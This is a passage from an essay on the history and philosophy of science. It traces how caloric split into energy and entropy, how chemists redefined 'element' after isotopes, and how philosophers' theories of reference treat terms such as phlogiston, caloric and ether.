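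In 1850 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius kept Carnot's theorem while giving up the conservation of heat. This required repairing step 4 of the proof. If energy is conserved, the leftover work must come from the heat of the condenser, which cools. Together the two engines would create no energy, but they would turn heat from their surroundings into work without any other effect. Clausius ruled this out with a new principle, that heat does not pass from a colder body to a hotter one unless something else changes too.

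Clausius then found a quantity that does pass through a reversible engine unchanged. In 1854 he showed that the heat the engine takes in, divided by the temperature at which it takes it in, equals the heat it gives out, divided by the temperature at which it gives it out. (These temperatures are measured in kelvins (K) from absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature.) In 1865 he named this quantity entropy.

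The concept of energy also changed the meaning of "heat". Laplace had assumed that the heat in a gas depends only on its present pressure and volume, as it must if heat is a fluid stored inside. Saslow points out that the amount of heat a gas has taken in depends on how it reached that state. A gas can be warmed with a flame or by compression, and its final state doesn't show which was used. Physicists therefore use "heat" for energy moving from a hotter body to a colder one, and "internal energy" for the energy a body contains.

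### One fluid, two conservation laws

Two examples show what had gone wrong with the idea that caloric is conserved. Take first a reversible engine that works between a boiler at 600 K and a condenser at 300 K, and let it draw 600 joules of heat from the boiler:

- Energy: 600 J goes in, 300 J comes out as work, and 300 J goes to the condenser.
- Entropy: 600 J ÷ 600 K = 1 J/K goes in, and 300 J ÷ 300 K = 1 J/K comes out.

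Only half of the heat reaches the condenser, but all of the entropy does. Carnot's comparison with a waterfall is exact if we read "caloric" as entropy, because the work equals the entropy that falls multiplied by the drop in temperature (1 J/K × 300 K = 300 J).

Now mix 1 kg of water at 350 K with 1 kg at 290 K, as Black might have done. Both end at 320 K. It takes about 4,186 J to change the temperature of a kilogram of water by one degree, so the hot water loses 30 × 4,186 J, or about 126,000 J, and the cold water gains exactly as much. For entropy, we have to divide each small portion of heat by the temperature at which it moves and add up the results:

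- hot water: 4,186 × ln(320/350) = −375 J/K
- cold water: 4,186 × ln(320/290) = +412 J/K

Total entropy rises by about 37 J/K, because a joule of heat carries more entropy at a lower temperature. Here, caloric is conserved only if it means energy.

The physicist Arthur Lunn observed in *The Measurement of Heat and the Scope of Carnot's Principle* (1919) that Black assumed caloric was conserved in cases where energy is conserved and entropy increases, while Carnot assumed it in a case where entropy is conserved and thermal energy is not. Each was right about his own case. Lunn thought Carnot's only important mistake was to use other people's calorimeter measurements where he needed figures for entropy.

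Lunn compares caloric to the "amount" of air in a balloon that rises through water. If the balloon is closed, the mass of air stays the same while its volume grows. If air escapes at the right rate, the volume stays the same while the mass falls. Someone who used "amount" for both mass and volume would find it conserved each time, but would be wrong to conclude that the same quantity was conserved. He adds that it is not rare for one concept to split into two like this. "Quantity of motion" once covered both momentum and kinetic energy, which physicists now separate.

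The table below compares caloric's roles with the three modern quantities.

| What caloric was supposed to do | Internal energy | Heat (energy in transit) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be present in a body in a definite amount | yes | no | yes |
| Pass from hot bodies to cold ones | yes, as heat | yes | yes |
| Keep the same total when hot and cold water mix | yes | yes, one gains what the other loses | no, it rises |
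| Leave an ideal engine in the amount that entered | no | no | yes |
| Consist of particles that repel one another | no | no | no |

Caloric theory therefore worked for a wide but clearly limited range of problems. According to physics notes from the University of Virginia, it gives accurate predictions for any heat flow within or between bodies and fails only when heat turns into work or work into heat. Carnot's engines do turn heat into work, but his analysis succeeded because he used "caloric" to describe something else. So a goal stated in terms of caloric could be translated into more than one later concept.

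### Is entropy caloric under another name?

Some physicists think entropy is a much better successor to caloric than the other candidates. Callendar told the Physical Society of London in 1911 that entropy was "merely caloric under another name". He proposed to measure it in "carnots". One carnot is the quantity that can do one joule of work for each degree it falls, or 1 J/K. He would have changed only the old theory's assumption that caloric is always conserved. In his version, caloric stays constant in reversible processes, but friction and the direct flow of heat from hot to cold create more of it, and nothing ever destroys it.

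Callendar illustrated this with steam and ice on opposite sides of a metal partition. Each gram of steam that condenses at 100 °C gives up about 6 carnots. The heat melts 6.8 grams of ice at 0 °C, and the ice takes in about 8.2 carnots. The extra 2.2 carnots appear as the heat crosses the partition, and they measure the work an engine between the steam and the ice could have done.

Callendar also believed that Carnot had come close to this solution. Carnot had derived a simple formula in which the work is proportional to the quantity of caloric and to the fall in temperature, but he set it aside because it did not fit his data, which included the mistaken specific heats of Delaroche and Bérard. Callendar reasoned that if entropy is a quantity of something, a body should hold a finite amount of it, and none at absolute zero. He therefore predicted that specific heats would fall to zero as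 the temperature approached absolute zero, and experimenters were beginning to observe this decline.

The idea has had several revivals. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had compared entropy to the water in Carnot's waterfall in 1908. Georg Job based a textbook on the idea in 1972, without knowing Callendar's work. In 1985 the Karlsruhe physicist Gottfried Falk called entropy a resurrection of caloric and traced it back past Carnot to Black's "quantity of heat". His colleague Friedrich Herrmann has long taught physics on that basis. Herrmann and Pohlig (2021), in *Which Physical Quantity Deserves the Name “Quantity of Heat”?*, imagine that thermodynamics is complete but that its quantities have no names yet. They then list what people expect of an amount of heat:

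- A body contains it, and two bodies together contain the sum of their amounts.
- Adding it usually makes a body hotter, though it may instead boil or melt something.
- It flows by itself from a warmer body to a colder one.
- Flames, friction and electric currents generate it afresh.

Entropy meets all four conditions. Heat in the modern sense fails the first, since no body contains any. Herrmann and Pohlig also answer the old objection, which Hermann von Helmholtz pressed, that a heat substance would have to be conserved. Physicists now know that some processes create and destroy particles of matter, so even a real substance need not be conserved.

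This is a good argument for teaching entropy differently, but a weaker one for saying that the caloric theorists were talking about entropy. Herrmann and Pohlig's list of expectations includes generation by friction, which most caloric theorists denied, and leaves out the rule that a hot body loses as much heat as a cold one gains. Black's followers relied on that rule whenever they measured heat by mixing. Entropy doesn't follow it, so entropy would have failed a test too if the rule had been on the list. The claim that Black's quantity of heat was entropy is especially hard to accept, because his figures for latent heat are figures for energy. The claim is more plausible for Carnot's caloric, but he also took his quantities from calorimeters, and Callendar concedes that this was the one defect in his theory.

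In Ludwig Boltzmann's account, entropy measures how many arrangements of a body's molecules would look the same from outside, so it isn't a fluid of particles that push each other apart either. Callendar knew this but still recommended thinking of entropy as a material fluid, because an abstract quantity is easier to handle with a concrete picture. That advice would be just as good if nothing like caloric existed.

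Part of the disagreement is about words, which are as poor a guide here as they were with "atom" and "ether". Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, asks what we would now say if physicists had kept "caloric". If Clausius had used that name for his new quantity in 1865, textbooks might say that Carnot discovered the conservation of caloric in reversible engines and that later physicists learned how friction creates it. The experiments and equations would be the same. By contrast, physicists kept the word "heat" but gave up the idea that a body contains an amount of it.

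### Did the successes need a fluid?

The caloric theory appears on Laudan's list of successful theories whose central terms do not refer. Realists can answer this example if the fluid contributed nothing to the theory's success, as the philosopher Stathis Psillos argued in the 1990s. According to his selective realism, we should believe only the parts of a theory that produced its successful predictions. He holds that the caloric theory's successful predictions came from laws about the behaviour of heat, which physicists kept, and not from the claim that heat is a material fluid.

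The main derivations largely support him. Calculating the result of mixing hot and cold water requires only the assumption that the heat lost equals the heat gained. Laplace's correction needs the fact that rapid compression warms air, and Carnot's theorem needs the impossibility of getting work for nothing. None of them requires particles that repel each other. Some people saw this at the time. Lecture slides from NYU quote a writer who derives the heat conduction equation from the fluid theory, then substitutes the energy of vibrating molecules for the quantity of caloric and gets "manifestly the same result".

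Hasok Chang, who also defended phlogiston, disagrees. In *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2002), he contends that beliefs about the properties of material caloric, which later physicists rejected, were central to the theory's successes. The explanations of expansion and gas pressure, for example, depend entirely on repulsion between particles of caloric. Black was confident that latent heat must still be in the water because he thought of heat as something that cannot disappear. *Age of Invention Counting Caloric* suggests that Carnot, too, perhaps reached many of his conclusions because he thought of heat as matter, which steam merely carried from one place to another.

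Psillos and Chang are partly answering different questions. A belief can lead a scientist to a result without being a premise that the result needs. Carnot may have needed the waterfall analogy to think of his theorem, but anyone can now prove it without mentioning water or caloric. The premises matter more for the no-miracles argument, since realists want to know which claims must be true for the predictions to be correct. On that question, Psillos is right about mixing, sound and engines, and Chang is right about expansion and gas pressure. Whichever question we ask, Chang is also right that an idea's survival does not by itself show that it is true.

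Votsis and Schurz argue that something survived even in the case of expansion, the hardest example for Psillos. In the old explanation, more caloric means more repulsion, which means a larger volume. In the modern one, more molecular motion means more internal pressure, which means a larger volume. The things named are different, but the pattern of relations is the same. They call the case "refreshingly unambiguous" and count it as evidence for structural realism.

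It is less clear than that. The pattern shared by both theories is only that heating increases something that pushes outwards, and almost any explanation of expansion would include it. The pattern also fails for water between 0 and 4 °C, which shrinks as it warms because its molecules pack more closely as the open structure left over from ice breaks down. Latent heat is a better example for Votsis and Schurz, since physicists kept Black's distinction between heat that raises a body's temperature and heat that changes its state. They now explain the second kind as energy that loosens the bonds between molecules, and they can measure those bonds independently.

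To avoid picking out the useful parts of a theory with hindsight, Psillos proposed relying on the scientists of the time, who he thought could tell which of their claims the evidence supported. He quoted Black, who found difficulties in the fluid theory and stopped short of endorsing it, and a 1783 memoir in which Lavoisier and Laplace say that their measurements of heat hold whether heat is a fluid or a motion. Psillos concluded that leading scientists had suspended judgement about the fluid.

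Kyle Stanford replied in 2006 that Psillos had read these passages out of context. Black distrusted all theorising, as Scottish followers of Newton often did, so his caution is weak evidence of any particular doubt about caloric. He still called one version of the fluid theory "the most probable of any that I know", and rejected the rival theory that heat is motion because it did not fit his discoveries about latent heat. Lavoisier and Laplace had an obvious reason to begin neutrally, since they wanted supporters of both theories to adopt their new instrument. Later in the same memoir, they used a material fluid to explain particular phenomena.

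Philosophers disagree about whether history can decide between such readings. In *Pluralism in Historiography*, Katherina Kinzel stresses that historians select their facts and interpret them using theories, which is how rival accounts of one episode arise. Some philosophers infer that the dispute over caloric has no historical solution. In *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, Cañas (2025) argues that it does have one, because ordinary standards of good historical work are strong enough to rank the competing accounts of what Black and Lavoisier said about whether heat is a material substance.

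By those standards Stanford has the better case, especially on Lavoisier, because he takes in more of the texts and explains why their authors wrote as they did. His case undermines Psillos's method for finding the parts of a theory that will last, but it doesn't refute Psillos's point about the derivations, which would hold even if every chemist had believed in caloric. Lavoisier relied on the fluid to explain why bodies expand, why ice absorbs heat as it melts and why fires are hot, and there is no sign that he thought his successors could do without it.

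## Why did the word "element" survive?

Lavoisier's 1789 table of simple substances listed caloric beside oxygen. Chemists later dropped caloric but kept oxygen and the idea of a list of elements. Since then they have twice changed their account of what makes two samples the same element, first to the weight of the atoms and then to the charge of their nuclei. The word survived because each new account left most of the list, and most of what chemists did with it, unchanged.

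### From four elements to thirty-three

Aristotle built his four elements from two pairs of opposites. Air was hot and wet, water cold and wet, fire hot and dry, and earth cold and dry. When elements combined, these qualities blended, and no part of the product was still fire or earth. Hendry (2019) explains in *Elements and (first) principles in chemistry* that Aristotle thought the elements were present in a compound only potentially, meaning that they could be recovered from it.

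Chemists in the seventeenth century usually counted three, four or five elements, and often chose them without doing any experiments. In 1661 Robert Boyle defined elements as the simple bodies that make up all others and that those others ultimately break down into, but he didn't say which bodies these were. Lavoisier turned the definition into a working rule that chemists should treat any substance they have found no way to break down as an element until an experiment proves them wrong.

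His table had 33 entries. Twenty-three of them, including oxygen, hydrogen, sulphur and seventeen metals, are still elements. Five were "earths" such as lime and magnesia, which are really metals combined with oxygen. Three were "radicals" that nobody had isolated, and the other two were light and caloric.

Lavoisier did not follow his own rule consistently. Nobody had broken down muriatic acid (hydrochloric acid), so it should have been in the table. He listed an unknown "muriatic radical" instead because he was certain that all acids contained oxygen, but muriatic acid contains none. He also left out soda and potash, which nobody had broken down either, because he thought they were evidently compounds, which turned out to be correct.

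In *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, Hendry (2006) concludes that Lavoisier was working with a second idea of an element, which he never stated. In this sense, an element is a component of other substances, survives chemical change, and helps to explain how its compounds behave. Aristotle would have denied that elements survive chemical change, but Lavoisier needed to assume it because he named compounds after the elements in them and traced elements through reactions by weight. This idea lasted much longer than his official definition.

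### Atomic weight

In the early nineteenth century, John Dalton explained how elements survive in their compounds. He proposed that each element has its own kind of atom, that all atoms of an element have the same weight, and that chemical reactions only rearrange atoms.

Nobody could weigh an atom, so chemists worked out relative weights from the proportions in which elements combine. Water contains about 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. Dalton assumed that water contains one atom of each, which would make an oxygen atom 8 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. If water contains two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom, the figure is 16. Chemists disagreed about such cases until they adopted a common method after a congress at Karlsruhe in 1860.

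Once chemists agreed on atomic weights, Dmitri Mendeleev could arrange the elements in his periodic table of 1869. He found that similar chemical properties recur at intervals as atomic weight increases. He used this pattern to correct some weights and to leave gaps for undiscovered elements. Chemists later discovered gallium and germanium, which filled two of the gaps.

Mendeleev also stated openly what Lavoisier had taken for granted, that an element is something common to a pure substance and its compounds. Chlorine is a poisonous green gas, but there is no green gas in table salt, so the chlorine in the periodic table can't be the gas itself. The only feature he knew to be the same in both was atomic weight, which, he wrote, "belongs not to coal or the diamond, but to carbon". He believed an atom's weight determines how it behaves. In 1902 he even gave the ether a place in the table,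 as a very light and almost inert gas.

### Forty elements in ten places

The trouble with atomic weight came from radioactivity. Uranium and thorium decay into a series of other substances, some of which chemists could not separate from elements they already knew. By 1911 the British chemist Frederick Soddy had concluded that radium, mesothorium 1 and thorium X were chemically identical, although they had different atomic weights and decayed in different ways. In a 1913 report, reprinted in *Elements and Atoms*, he counted more than forty "distinct elements" in ten places of the periodic table. He called elements that share a place isotopes, from the Greek for "same place".

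The same thing soon turned up outside radioactivity. In 1913 Francis Aston, working with the physicist J. J. Thomson in Cambridge, found that neon, which has an atomic weight of 20.2, contains atoms of weight 20 and others of weight 22. Aston at first thought he might have discovered a new gas, "meta-neon" (Kragh, 2011, *The isotope effect*). Chlorine turned out to be about 76% atoms of weight 35 and 24% atoms of weight 37, which gives the average of 35.5 that chemists had measured. Mendeleev's atomic weights were therefore averages over mixtures rather than properties of single atoms.

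Isotopes share the charge of the nucleus, the small positive core of the atom. This charge is equal to the number of protons, which chemists call the atomic number. The philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri credits the idea of atomic number to a Dutch econometrician, Anton van den Broek. In 1913 the physicist Henry Moseley found a way to measure it. He made elements give off X-rays and found that the frequency of the strongest line follows a simple rule:

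frequency ∝ (atomic number − 1)²

Moseley's rule cleared up an old puzzle about cobalt and nickel. Chemists had put cobalt first because of the two elements' chemical properties, although it has a slightly higher atomic weight (58.9 against 58.7). If cobalt is number 27 and nickel 28, nickel's X-ray frequency should be 27² ÷ 26² = 1.078 times cobalt's, and modern measurements give 1.079. The chemists had the right order, and atomic weight was a good but imperfect guide to it.

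### Fajans against Paneth

Kasimir Fajans, a Polish chemist in Karlsruhe, thought isotopes were different elements. He called a group of elements that share a place in the periodic table a "pleiade". Friedrich Paneth and Georg von Hevesy, in Vienna, argued in 1914 that isotopes count as one element because they can replace each other in crystals and in electrochemical reactions.

Fajans had a good argument from physics that isotopes cannot be chemically identical in every respect. *Philosopher-Scientists at the Interface of Physics and Chemistry* (Nye, 2015) traces it to an unpublished paper by the young Michael Polanyi, who had calculated that substances with different atomic weights must have different free energies. Free energy determines which way a reaction goes and how far.

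In 1916 Paneth admitted that isotopes differ in some properties, but argued that chemists should still use one name for them. Ruthenberg (2009), in *Paneth, Kant, and the philosophy of chemistry*, gives his example. A chemist has two samples of lead, one of atomic weight 207.2 and the other of 206.0. Mixed in equal parts, they make a sample of atomic weight 206.6 that passes every chemical test for an element. If a difference in weight makes a different element, the chemist has made a new element by mixing two others, and could make any number more by changing the proportions. Paneth proposed instead that two samples are the same element if, once mixed, they "cannot be separated by any chemical means".

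No experiment showed that Fajans was wrong about the facts. Isotopes do differ in free energy, as Polanyi had calculated. In Nye's account, the discovery by Aston and others that isotopes are common settled the matter. While isotopes seemed peculiar to a few radioactive substances, chemists could call each one an element with little disruption. Once neon and chlorine turned out to be mixtures of isotopes, the same policy would have meant that familiar elements no longer counted as elements, and chemists would have had no word for what they had called elements for a century.

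A German commission adopted atomic number as the mark of an element in 1921, and an international committee did the same in 1923. As Ruthenberg points out, the committees sided with Paneth without using the definition he had recommended in a 1916 paper. He mentioned nuclear charge in that paper but preferred chemical separation as the test, which a chemist could carry out at the bench. Some chemists still thought nuclear charge was a matter for physicists, because the link between the charge, the atom's electrons and its chemical behaviour was not yet well understood.

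### Deuterium

In 1932 Harold Urey discovered deuterium, an isotope of hydrogen twice as heavy as the ordinary kind. He found it through a slight shift in the lines of hydrogen's spectrum. Niels Bohr had realised in 1913 that the mass of the nucleus should affect the wavelengths an atom emits. For deuterium his theory gives a shift of 2.7 parts in 10,000, or about 0.18 nanometres for hydrogen's red line at 656.3 nanometres.

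Chemists could separate the two isotopes by electrolysis, that is, by passing a current through water. The German chemist Ida Noddack therefore argued that they were not chemically identical, and she proposed a system of about 260 "isotope-elements". The three tests that chemists had used now gave three different sets of answers:

| Test for being the same element | Two isotopes of lead | Hydrogen and deuterium |
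|---|---|---|
| Same atomic weight (Dalton, Mendeleev) | different | different |
| Chemically inseparable (Paneth in 1916) | same | different |
| Same nuclear charge (the 1923 decision) | same | same |

Chemists classed deuterium as hydrogen. After turning to philosophy, Polanyi used this as an example of how scientists change the meaning of a word without announcing it. In the early 1920s, chemists thought of isotopes as inseparable and as having the same atomic number. After 1932, they stopped requiring isotopes to be inseparable. They did acknowledge the difference by giving deuterium its own name and symbol, which they don't do for the isotopes of chlorine or lead.

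Heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, slows some metabolic processes by a factor of six or seven, and fish die in it. Hendry calls hydrogen "a monster, not a paradigm" because its isotopes differ so much. One extra neutron doubles the weight of a hydrogen atom, but two extra neutrons add only about 6% to the weight of a chlorine atom and slow its reactions by about 1%.

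### Discovery or decision?

Did chemists in 1923 discover what "hydrogen" and "lead" had meant all along, or did they decide what the words would mean from then on? Hendry thinks they made a discovery. His argument runs as follows:

1. Lavoisier used the name of an element for something that survives chemical change and whose presence explains how its compounds behave.
2. His method of preparing hydrogen collected atoms with a nuclear charge of 1, whatever their weight. He got almost entirely the light isotope, but only because his starting materials contained so little of the heavy one.
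3. Of the properties that survive chemical change, nuclear charge has by far the greatest influence on chemical behaviour, because it determines how the atom's electrons are arranged.
4. So the names already picked out atoms by their nuclear charge, more than a century before anyone had heard of it.

Hendry could have drawn more support from Paneth's mixed lead than he does. Every sample of chlorine that chemists had prepared was a mixture of two isotopes, so if "chlorine" had meant atoms of a single weight, the word would never have applied to the gas chemists called chlorine. Dalton's claim that the atoms of an element all weigh the same is easier to understand as a mistake about elements than as part of what "element" meant. Hendry adds that keeping atomic weight as the test would have been the radical choice, because it would have required rebuilding the periodic table.

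The philosopher Joseph LaPorte thinks that chemists made a decision. According to the publisher's description of LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, scientists find that sentences about natural kinds were vague in the language of earlier speakers, and refine the words to make the sentences true. His main argument is a thought experiment, which Hendry summarises. Scientists who have never heard of isotopes travel to a planet whose rivers and lakes are full of heavy water. They see that fish from Earth soon die in it and conclude that it isn't water. Meanwhile, their colleagues at home discover isotopes and decide that heavy water is a kind of water. Both groups learned the word in the same classrooms, and nothing in their training clearly makes the travellers wrong.

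Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the historical record, though he rejects LaPorte's view that the old words were vague. He prefers the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's idea of "open texture", which means that a word can be clear in every case people have met and still not settle whether it applies in a new one. "Mother" was clear until doctors could implant one woman's egg in another woman's womb. Schloeder argues that the discovery of isotopes made "lead" unclear in the same way. In 1913 Soddy predicted that the end product of radium's decay would be lead, and mentioned that his colleague Alexander Russell took this product to be a different element that could not be separated from lead. If the old meaning of "lead" had settled who was right, chemists should have treated the question as a matter of fact and investigated it. Schloeder finds no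 sign that they did, and concludes that they chose the more convenient way of talking.

Schloeder goes too far in saying that there is no trace of a debate about what elements really are. Fajans, Paneth and Hevesy had that debate in print, and Paneth's 1916 paper was about the concepts of element and atom. But the way Paneth argued helps Schloeder's case. He listed the difficulties that would follow from one usage and recommended another, without claiming to have found out what "element" had always meant. Soddy's usage was also unsettled. He wrote of forty distinct elements in one publication and treated inseparable substances as one element in another. Scientific American's *The Complexity of the Chemical Elements* offered another wording, in which a chemical element is "a type of element" whose members are alike only chemically.

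Scerri (2006) also criticizes Hendry's argument, in *On the Continuity of Reference of the Elements*. He objects that what Hendry says about oxygen doesn't hold for all elements, and doubts that scientists' intentions can settle what their words refer to. Intentions alone are certainly not enough, because Lavoisier had the same ones for caloric, which he thought was a component of every gas and explained why it was a gas. Hendry can reply that the world also has to contain something that fits those intentions. Names such as "gold" and "lead" are harder for him to explain, because people used them for thousands of years before any chemist had Lavoisier's intentions. Hendry accepts that the meaning of such a name may once have been indeterminate, unless something else had fixed it.

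Hendry seems right about most elements. For chlorine or lead, nuclear charge explains nearly everything chemists wanted to explain, and weight explains almost nothing. His third step is weaker for hydrogen, where weight also survives chemical change and extra weight makes some reactions several times slower. Lavoisier wrote nothing that settles whether a difference that large should count. Chemists had a good reason to ignore it, because they wanted one rule for all the elements and only nuclear charge worked for the rest. That was a reason to choose nuclear charge, but it doesn't show that earlier chemists had already chosen it. An AI with the goal of producing carbon might similarly find, when it learned of carbon-14, that its goal didn't settle whether carbon-14 counts.

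The gap was still much narrower than it was for caloric, whose roles physicists had to divide between energy and entropy. With "element", one candidate took over nearly all of the old uses, and the disagreement was about the rest. For the same reason, Brad Wray's description of the change as a scientific revolution is misleading. Scerri replies that Thomas Kuhn's criteria for a revolution may fit the move from Ptolemy's astronomy to Copernicus's, but do not fit this change. Hendry likewise sees an old concept in a new theoretical setting, because elements have played the same part in explaining chemical change since Lavoisier.

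### Why oxygen and not phlogiston?

Lavoisier was badly wrong about oxygen. He named it from the Greek for "acid-former" because he found that sulphur, phosphorus and nitrogen form acids when they combine with it, and stronger acids when they combine with more of it. But muriatic acid contains no oxygen, and chemists now explain the acidity of such substances by the hydrogen ions they release in water. He also thought that oxygen gas was full of caloric. Why did chemists abandon phlogiston because of Stahl's mistakes but keep oxygen despite Lavoisier's?

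Hasok Chang raises this question in *The Persistence of Epistemic Objects Through Scientific Change* (2011), where an "epistemic object" is roughly a thing as scientists conceive of it in their research. He complains that scientists have often been careless about which of these objects they keep or eliminate, and that historians and philosophers have been too ready to accept the results. The comparison is fair, and there are several ways to explain the different outcomes.

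One reason the word "oxygen" survived and "caloric" didn't is that chemists could collect oxygen in a jar, while nobody ever had a sample of caloric. Anyone who heats red mercury calx gets the same gas that Priestley and Lavoisier got, whatever they believe about acids, and can keep calling it oxygen even if they change their mind about everything else.

But a sample is not enough, because the chemists who identified phlogiston with hydrogen had one too. They could have kept "phlogiston" as the name of that gas, but only by giving up almost everything else they believed about phlogiston, starting with its presence in metals and charcoal. Lavoisier's two mistakes about oxygen were serious, but chemists could remove them and still keep most of his chemistry, including his account of rusting and of water.

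A sample is not strictly necessary either. Lavoisier's table included a "fluoric radical" that nobody had seen. Chemists kept looking for it because they knew its compounds, and Henri Moissan isolated it, as fluorine, in 1886.

Continuity in the laboratory explains less than one might expect. Smelters went on heating ores with charcoal as they had in Stahl's time, but this did not preserve his word "phlogiston". Oxygen had an advantage because chemists who analysed a compound reported how much oxygen it contained by weight, and they could compare their figures with older ones even after they had abandoned Lavoisier's theory of acids. The only such figures for phlogiston were negative.

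Convention also helped. The naming system Lavoisier and his colleagues published in 1787 built the names of compounds from the names of their elements, so every "oxide" mentioned oxygen. As Hendry notes, supporters of phlogiston complained that this wrote the existence of oxygen into the language of chemistry and left no room for phlogiston. They had a point, because each compound named this way made the element harder to rename.

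Convention settled only the label, though. When Davy concluded in 1810 that "oxygenated muriatic acid" was an element, he renamed it chlorine, after its pale green colour. Chemists accepted the new name and went on preparing the same gas. They never gave oxygen a more accurate name, and in German it is still *Sauerstoff*, "acid stuff".

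## Did the abandoned words refer to anything?

Chemists kept Lavoisier's name for oxygen and dropped Priestley's "dephlogisticated air", but Priestley's phrase may still have referred to the same gas when he used it. Whether it did matters for the dispute over realism, because Laudan's counterexamples have to be successful theories whose central terms refer to nothing. It also matters for an agent whose goal is defined by an outdated word, because the agent can hardly keep pursuing the word's referent if the word never had one.

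Philosophers have proposed several general theories of how a theoretical term gets its referent, and we can compare them by applying each to the same five words. Nearly everyone agrees that "oxygen" refers to oxygen and "phlogiston" refers to nothing, so a theory that gets either wrong has a serious problem. It is harder to say whether "dephlogisticated air", "caloric" and "ether" referred to anything.

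### Fitting a description

According to the descriptive theory, a word refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. In 1970 the philosopher David Lewis worked out a version for theoretical terms:

1. Write the theory as one long sentence: "Phlogiston is in everything that burns, it leaves as the thing burns, and it turns a calx into metal when it enters."
2. Replace the new term with a variable: "x is in everything that burns, x leaves as the thing burns..."
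3. The term refers to the one thing that makes this sentence true.

In symbols, if T(phlogiston) is the whole theory, phlogiston is the only x for which T(x) is true. Scientists rarely get a theory exactly right, so Lewis also allowed a term to refer to something that fits the theory closely enough.

By this test "phlogiston" refers to nothing. Phlogiston was supposed to leave a burning substance, but oxygen enters it, and electrons are present in ash and calx, which were thought to lack phlogiston. "Dephlogisticated air" meant air from which phlogiston had been removed, so it refers to nothing either. "Caloric" and "ether" also fail, because there is no conserved fluid of particles that repel each other and no mechanical medium that fills space and carries light. Lavoisier's "oxygen" is less certain. He described it as the source of all acidity, which nothing is, so the word refers only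 if a fairly loose fit is enough.

*How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer* (Rivat, 2025) describes the difficulty of deciding how loose the requirements for reference should be. If we require a referent to have a long list of properties, words will keep losing their referents as theories change, but if we require only a few, very different things may fit equally well. For example, internal energy and entropy both fit "something that bodies contain and that passes from hot ones to cold ones".

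Another objection comes from Thomas Kuhn's work on scientific revolutions. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, explains that if descriptions fix a term's referent, scientists who change most of the description also change what the term refers to. Two chemists with very different theories of oxygen would then be talking about different things, so they would not really disagree.

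### Naming the cause

In the early 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed that words get their referents through causal contact with things. Someone points to a sample and names it, and other people pick up the name from them. The word then refers to all things of the same kind as the sample, whatever anyone believes about them. Sankey's *Translation Failure Between Theories* reports that they also suggested a scientist can name something unobservable as whatever is responsible for certain observed effects.

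This works well for "oxygen", because Lavoisier had a sample of it. Priestley had one too, so "dephlogisticated air" also referred to oxygen, and the two men disagreed about the same gas. In 1982 Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg extended the idea to the ether, suggesting that physicists had used the word for whatever plays a certain causal role in the behaviour of light. The electromagnetic field plays that role, so perhaps the physicists had been referring to the field.

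Laudan replied in 1984 that this confuses what scientists were trying to explain with what they used to explain it. By the same reasoning, Aristotle would have been talking about the curved spacetime of general relativity when he said that heavy bodies fall because they seek their natural place.

Cummiskey makes the same complaint with phlogiston. The philosopher Michael Devitt held that a theoretical term refers to the aspects of reality that prompted its use. But by our best science, oxygen prompted chemists to devise the phlogiston theory, so on this view "phlogiston" would refer to oxygen. Devitt didn't want that result and suggested in conversation that the aspect has to be "appropriate". Cummiskey answers that this is uninformative until someone says what makes an aspect appropriate. Without that, every theoretical term would refer to something, and the realist's claim that the terms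 of mature sciences typically refer would be trivial. Sankey adds that a term could then fail to refer only if the phenomenon it was meant to explain was bogus or had no cause, yet scientists often conclude that a term refers to nothing.

Oxygen is only one candidate for the cause of burning. A fire also needs fuel and enough heat to start it, and electrons pass from the fuel to the oxygen as the fuel burns. The description "whatever causes burning" doesn't single out one of these. Pointing at a sample has a similar weakness, known as the qua problem. The gas in Priestley's jar is a sample of oxygen, but it is also a sample of gas and of matter in general, and pointing at the jar doesn't settle which kind he is naming. He has to add a description, if only "this *kind of air*".

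### Mixing the two

Most later theories therefore combine causal contact with a description. Sankey thinks that for unobservable things, the description must include how the thing produces its effects. In Lavoisier's theory, caloric escapes from a fire as oxygen gas combines and gives it up. If "phlogiston" had meant only "what escapes from a fire", Lavoisier would have had to agree that phlogiston exists. But phlogiston theorists thought that phlogiston was in the fuel beforehand and that burning was its departure, and nothing in Lavoisier's theory fits that description.

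Stathis Psillos, who defended realism against the caloric example, has the best-known hybrid. As Rivat reconstructs it, a term refers to a thing under three conditions:

- Scientists use the term for the cause of certain observed phenomena.
- The thing fits the core of the theory's causal explanation of those phenomena.
- That core picks out properties of the thing that the explanation cannot do without.

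Psillos concluded that "phlogiston" refers to nothing but that "ether", as Maxwell used it, referred to the electromagnetic field. The ether and the field were both supposed to be continuous, to store the energy of light and to carry it at a finite speed. Rivat objects, following Steven French, that Maxwell's ether was also mechanical and made of molecules, and the field is neither. We could leave those properties out of the core description, but it would then require so little that it might also fit a background spacetime containing photons. This is the old difficulty about how many properties to require, now applied to the choice of the core.

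Cummiskey instead explains reference through metaphor, an idea he takes from the philosopher Richard Boyd. Scientists often introduce a term by comparing something unknown with something familiar, and find out later how far the comparison holds. Physicists compared the ether to a liquid that carries waves, and caloric to water held in a sponge. Cummiskey thinks such a term refers if something real underlies the phenomena and resembles the familiar thing in important ways. We are justified in believing that it refers when scientists can work out the comparison in increasing detail. Caloric theorists predicted a great deal about melting, boiling and expansion but never learned much about caloric itself, so he concludes that "caloric" referred to nothing. He says the same of "phlogiston" and "ether".

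This explains why a theory can make good predictions even if its central term refers to nothing. But whether we judge a term to be empty depends heavily on which metaphor we pick. If we use Carnot's waterfall instead of the sponge, "caloric" has a much better claim to refer to something, because the waterfall comparison holds exactly for entropy.

### Priestley, the mice and the gas

In work published between 1978 and 1993, Philip Kitcher gave up the assumption that a word refers to the same thing every time someone uses it. Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, set out his three ways in which a particular use gets its referent. A speaker may intend to refer to whatever fits a description, or to something present. Often, speakers mean what others meant by the word, or what they meant by it earlier. Kitcher calls the set of ways in which a community fixes a word's referents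 the word's reference potential.

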